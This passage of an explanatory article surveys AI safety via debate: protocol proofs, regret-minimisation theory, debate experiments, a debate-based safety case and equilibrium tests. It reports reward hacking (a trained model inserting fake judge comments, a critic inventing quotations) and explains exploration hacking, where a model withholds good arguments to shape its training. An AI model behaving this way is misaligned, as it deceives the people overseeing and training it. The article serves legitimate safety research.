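1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for it.
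4. After d levels, a person judges the last claim.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the definition of stability. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest sum of all the weights that meets this condition. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form one of these sets, so if Bob uses the weights with the smallest sum and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a wrong one. In the example of 66 supporting studies out of 99, he picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one.

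Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 runs would give him a 95 percent chance of catching a lie. If every step had 99 subclaims, checking the full argument would require examining 9.5 billion final claims.

Bob now needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any subclaim is true. Where that dependence is simple, a short program could play his part without training. To play optimally, Bob only has to follow instructions, which a trained model could certainly do.

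The proof requires more of Alice. It assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and never makes a mistake. A liar may lose only one run in 1,024. An honest Alice who gives a wrong answer to one final claim in a thousand loses about as often, so the judge cannot tell the two apart. The same happens if the person judging the final claims wrongly rejects one true claim in a thousand. Few kinds of human judgement are that reliable, so long arguments would need either a much lower ρ or several people to judge each final claim.

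| Protocol | What an honest Alice must do | What an honest Bob must do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | play perfectly, however much computation that takes | the same | every question, any opponent |
| Doubly-efficient | write out the whole argument without error | find a wrong step by repeating the computation | every question, any opponent |
| Prover-estimator | answer every subclaim of a stable argument | give estimates that this Alice cannot tell from the truth | on average over questions, with a Bob suited to Alice |
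| Li and colleagues' protocol | answer every subclaim of a stable argument | measure sensitivity and choose at random | every question, any opponent, after enough runs |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and read their answers. Such a protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ to find a flaw, even if Bob is honest and sees the whole argument at once. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works, or perhaps make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

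If Bob needs so little skill, the judge may not need a second AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. They show how to check the work of a single AI when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. If that fraction is 1 percent, their most efficient protocol needs roughly hundreds of human judgements, however long the computation is. It relies on cryptography to stop the AI from changing its answers later. It also requires the computation to be specified in full beforehand, whereas Alice can break up her claim during the debate.

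### Learning to play with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves

These proofs all show what good strategies can achieve, but not how debaters would learn them. Hazan (2023) pointed out in a talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, that a debate may have about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strategies. Standard no-regret methods have to keep track of every strategy, so nobody could run them on such a game.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Hazan's talk, studies methods that avoid this. Suppose a game has N possible actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With these methods, a player's average regret per round after T rounds is at most proportional to √(ln N / T). If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 693. Ignoring the constant, average regret falls to 0.05 after about 280,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about 7 million. When both players' average regret is this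 low, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

The result depends on what Chen and colleagues call a smooth optimisation oracle. The player adds a random bonus to the value of every possible action, and the oracle finds the action with the highest total against everything the opponent has played so far. This counts as a single step in the theory. The randomness is essential because a player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows this rule can win every time. Hazan and Koren had earlier proved that with exact best replies and no randomness, an efficient method can have regret proportional to √N, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰.

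The theorem therefore reduces finding an equilibrium to finding best replies, and assumes that an AI can find them. The Go and chess experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, because some trained attackers never found existing weaknesses. No language model finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements either, let alone after adding a separate random bonus to each.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5, using 100 reading-comprehension questions. They imitated the random bonuses by adding noise to the judge's scores and making the debaters' choice of words more random. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than without them (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, since they tried three variants and only this one passed the usual threshold. The debaters received no training, and each debate lasted at most five rounds. With T = 5 and N =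 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on average regret is far above 1, the largest value average regret can take, so the theorem does not explain the result.

The theory also treats each statement as a separate action. A strategy for a debate with several turns is a plan for answering anything the opponent might say. If Bob answers one 1,000-bit statement with another, he has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies to each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements. If N is the number of such plans, ln N is about 693 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the guarantee again requires far too many rounds. Hazan says the algorithm is not yet practical and expects its ideas, such as where to add randomness, to be more useful.

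## What experiments with trained debaters show

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a game so small that a search program could play it almost perfectly, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent. Later experiments use language models, whose debates are far too large to search. Only some of these experiments train the debaters, and the reported gains are small, about two to four percentage points. None of them measures how close the debaters came to optimal play.

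### Debating a picture one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge:

1. Each debater says which digit the image shows. One must tell the truth and the other must lie.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, until the judge has four or six. They may reveal only pixels that belong to the digit, not the black background.
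3. The judge, a neural network, scores all ten digits based on the revealed pixels. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins.

The judge had learned beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it did not change during the experiment. The debaters had no training and chose each move with a Monte Carlo tree search of 10,000 simulations. The search could run the judge on any set of pixels, so the debaters could check how it would react, whereas a trained debater has to predict its judge's reaction to an unfamiliar argument.

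The liar could try all nine false digits, and the honest debater had to beat every one of them to win the image.

| Pixels revealed | Judge sees random pixels | Liar may change its answer | Liar commits, one game per lie | Liar commits, three games per lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 87.7% | 88.9% |

For the last column, Irving and colleagues averaged three games for each lie before picking the liar's most successful lie. If both sides played perfectly, repeating a game would never change the result, so the difference between 87.7 and 88.9 percent shows that the search sometimes made mistakes. Because the liar has nine chances, an honest debater that should win every game but loses one in a hundred by accident would lose about 9 percent of the images. Averaging reduces the effect of such accidents, but not of mistakes that the search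 makes every time. Either side can make those repeated mistakes, so perfect play might give a result somewhat above or below 88.9 percent.

Most of the remaining 11 percent probably comes from the judge and the rules. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, so revealing more of the 5 does little to refute the lie. The honest debater could refute it by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules do not allow this, so better play cannot prevent these losses.

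The four-pixel game is small enough to solve exactly. A typical digit has about 150 pixels the debaters may reveal, and the judge's scores do not depend on who revealed a pixel or when, so each image has about 20 million possible final positions. A program could run the judge on each one and work backwards, as is done to build a tablebase, to find which images an honest debater can win. Comparing those results with actual play would separate the debaters' mistakes from the judge's.

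### Language models that argue better

Researchers studying debates in English have usually asked whether judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

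Khan and colleagues made their debaters stronger without training them, either by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive, or by revising a draft after a model criticised it. With the best debaters, AI judges answered 76 percent of questions correctly and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without help. In a tournament among 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones also led to more accurate verdicts, because their persuasiveness helped them more when they defended the right answer. In "consultancy", where a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

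These results depend partly on the story being hidden from the judge, since a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. In 2024, a Google DeepMind group led by Zachary Kenton extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that stronger debaters were linked to more accurate judges in reading comprehension but not in the other tasks.

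Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters, again on questions about hidden stories. They first had a small model, Llama 3 8B, imitate existing debates, then had it debate copies of itself. Each time the debater being trained was due to speak, they generated two alternative speeches, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. They then trained the model to make the more successful speech more likely. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent. Although the training never used the correct answers, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

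However, the debaters do not seem to have improved by learning to refute each other. The judge was right 77 percent of the time in real debates and 75 percent of the time when the models wrote their speeches without seeing the opposing side. It was as accurate in debates with one round, which leave no room for a reply, as in debates with two. Training did change the debaters' use of evidence, and they quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The theory of debate relies on each side exposing the other's errors, so this experiment barely tests it.

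Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden information. Their judge saw both a programming or visual logic problem and a proposed solution. One untrained model defended its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the first model, for three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument again made no measurable difference.

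People may make better use of a debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) held debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

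### Training against a weaker judge

The largest training experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles in debates about mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. Reinforcement learning updated the single network that played both roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

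Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without Bob and 74.7 percent with him. It reached 77.3 percent when the true answers replaced the judge, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between accuracy without Bob and accuracy with the true answers. The two-point difference comes from three runs without Bob and four with him, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain than their statistics suggest.

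Without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and she did this in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than any small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer working on questions without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

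The same experiment shows why near-optimal play is not always desirable. In early trials with no limit on critique length, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Without this penalty, optimal play against this judge would probably have meant more misleading critiques. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob began inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. This is better evidence for longer debates than the earlier experiments, although Alice's replies also became more aggressive.

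### Does a stronger critic help?

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Arcadia Alignment, used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Some tests added 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then scored the completed debates. Each question with replies required more than 50,000 calls to the debater and cost about $500.

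The result is a small game tree that a program can solve by working backwards. Suppose there are only two solutions with two critiques each, and the judge gives these chances that the solution is correct:

| Solution | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Solution A does better if the critic chooses a critique at random, but solution B does better if the critic always finds the more damaging one. Arcadia Alignment could vary how carefully each side chose, for example by letting it pick the best of one, five or ten options.

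On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw no critique, but raised it when the judge saw one. Letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques, instead of a random one, had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the selected solutions. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they could not have detected a small effect.

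Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train Bob too, because in their preliminary tests, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one. The two findings may be compatible. Unlike choosing among 50 existing solutions, a long training run can produce new tricks, which a fixed critic never learns to answer.

Kenton and colleagues also found that Bob learned to tell whether a solution was correct fairly well when trained to do so directly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too unreliable or too hard to persuade. Bob's limited success in the main experiment may therefore be due more to the judge than to his own ability.

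### Why accuracy does not measure optimal play

Computing a debater's exploitability requires either the game value or the best possible response to that debater. Both depend on how the judge would react to every possible statement. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible critiques of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody can rule out that one of them would change the verdict. MNIST pixels can be checked one by one, and so can a list of 50 critiques, but the solution for the list applies only to those 50. Similarly, the poker program that was close to equilibrium with a few bet sizes lost heavily when its opponent used others.

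Researchers report accuracy on questions with known answers, which does not measure how close the debaters come to optimal play. In the MNIST game, perfect debaters would probably still leave the judge wrong on many images. A judge could also be right about a debate between two weak players because the liar missed a winning argument. Kenton and colleagues reached 77.3 percent accuracy by training on true answers, which measures how well the model can learn mathematics. That figure is not the value of their debate game, which depends on how well anyone could play Alice or Bob in front of that judge.

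### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The argument makes four main claims:

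1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives few wrong answers.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim says that the debaters play almost optimally. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three parts:

| Subclaim | Proposed evidence | State of the evidence |
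|---|---|---|
| Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays an approximate global equilibrium | a mathematical proof | proofs exist for certain debates, under strict conditions |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | more training brings little extra reward, and the outputs look reasonable | developers can measure this |
| This local equilibrium is an approximate global equilibrium | training can find the global one in a reasonable time, and the debaters have not avoided better strategies | largely missing |

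In a local equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its strategy slightly, while in a global equilibrium, neither can gain by any change. Self-play kept making KataGo stronger but never revealed the ring attack, which shows how large the difference can be.

Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for the third subclaim, that training can find the global equilibrium. Efficient algorithms exist for similar games in which every strategy fits in a table, but debate strategies do not fit in one. They also worry that expressing what a model has learned from experience as a step-by-step argument could take an enormous number of steps. Guan and Hou have begun to test this kind of training in *When Debate Fails*, using reinforcement learning on prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended for the safety case.

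Buhl and colleagues think the main remaining danger is that a model might deliberately avoid good strategies during training, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. The board-game experiments suggest that accidental failures deserve at least as much attention, because the Nim agents and KataGo failed to find better strategies even though they had no reason to avoid them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind.

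### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model does. Suppose a debater would make a certain argument once in a million debates. A training run of 100,000 debates then has about a 90 percent chance of never including it, however highly the judge would have rated it. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training does not make that behaviour more common. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that withholds a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

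Chess and Go engines do not deliberately avoid good moves. KataGo's input is a board position and some information about the game, and nothing in its training gives it a reason to avoid a winning move. The random noise in AlphaZero's self-play also makes it try some moves that it rates poorly. A language model may be able to reason about its own training and may prefer some outcomes of it to others. If it withholds an argument, adding noise to its choice of words is unlikely to produce that argument. The failures of game engines are therefore not evidence of how common deliberate avoidance would be in language models.

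Competition should discourage debaters from withholding their best arguments, since a debater that does so ought to lose to one that uses them. Competition discourages this less when one network plays both sides, because neither copy is at a disadvantage if both avoid the same argument.

There is some evidence that training can overcome a simple form of resistance. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, but after enough training she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that was merely told to. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran experiments on exploration hacking in debate and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement.

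As one possible check, Buhl and colleagues suggest having a weaker model that the developer trusts generate many arguments, then selecting the best. If those arguments score higher than the stronger model's own, the stronger model is not playing as well as it could. The check cannot detect a withheld argument that the weaker model would never generate.

### Testing whether debaters are near equilibrium

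A more direct test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob, as researchers did to find KataGo's weaknesses. If Bob's average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.47, he could gain at least 0.07 by changing his strategy, so the pair was at least that far from equilibrium. The developer can then freeze Bob and train Alice. Buhl and colleagues propose the first step, training Bob against a frozen Alice, as a check for exploration hacking, since Alice's reward should fall if she has been leaving good arguments unused.

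A failed attempt to beat Alice proves much less than a successful one. KataGo looked safe when attackers got stuck in training, and a Bob who avoids certain arguments will not use them against Alice. Starting several attackers from different models would reduce both problems. If Bob wins by learning to fool the judge, the pair was still out of equilibrium, because equilibrium depends only on the judge's verdicts. But training Alice to fool the judge equally well would bring the pair closer to equilibrium without making either debater more honest.

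The test also cannot reach the precision that some proofs require. In the previous section's example of prover-estimator debate with five levels of argument, the allowed gain from switching strategies was only 0.0000024. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.1, even reducing the standard error of the average payoff to that size would take about 1.7 billion debates.

Developers can also check whether training has reached diminishing returns. A steady win rate doesn't show this, because both debaters might be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore had each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later versions of Alice did better against the same version of Bob until about 40 percent of the way through training, while Bob stopped improving at about 25 percent. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving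 and colleagues had feared. These results support the second subclaim of the safety case, that training has reached a local equilibrium. They provide little evidence about the third, because every opponent came from the same training run and differed only slightly from the version that Alice or Bob usually faced.

Researchers could use solved board games to check these tests. For example, two agents could debate a chess ending of queen against rook by playing from it, as Irving and colleagues suggest for Go. One agent claims that White can win, the other claims that the position is a draw, and each plays ten moves to support its claim. A simple program then judges who was right from the final position.

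Here a tablebase gives the true answer, but it does not directly give the value of the debate, because the judge can be wrong about the final position. To find that value, researchers would run the judge on every possible final position and work backwards through the ten moves, which is easy because there are only a few million positions with these pieces. If the value differs from the truth, the judge or the rules are at fault. A debater has made a mistake when the result of an actual debate differs from its value. If the debaters argued in English instead, the tablebase would still show who was right but not which statement was the mistake.

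Researchers could also compute the exact exploitability of debaters trained on this game, then estimate it separately by freezing one debater and training the other against it. Comparing the two results would show how much of a debater's true exploitability this test finds, which nobody can measure for debates in English.
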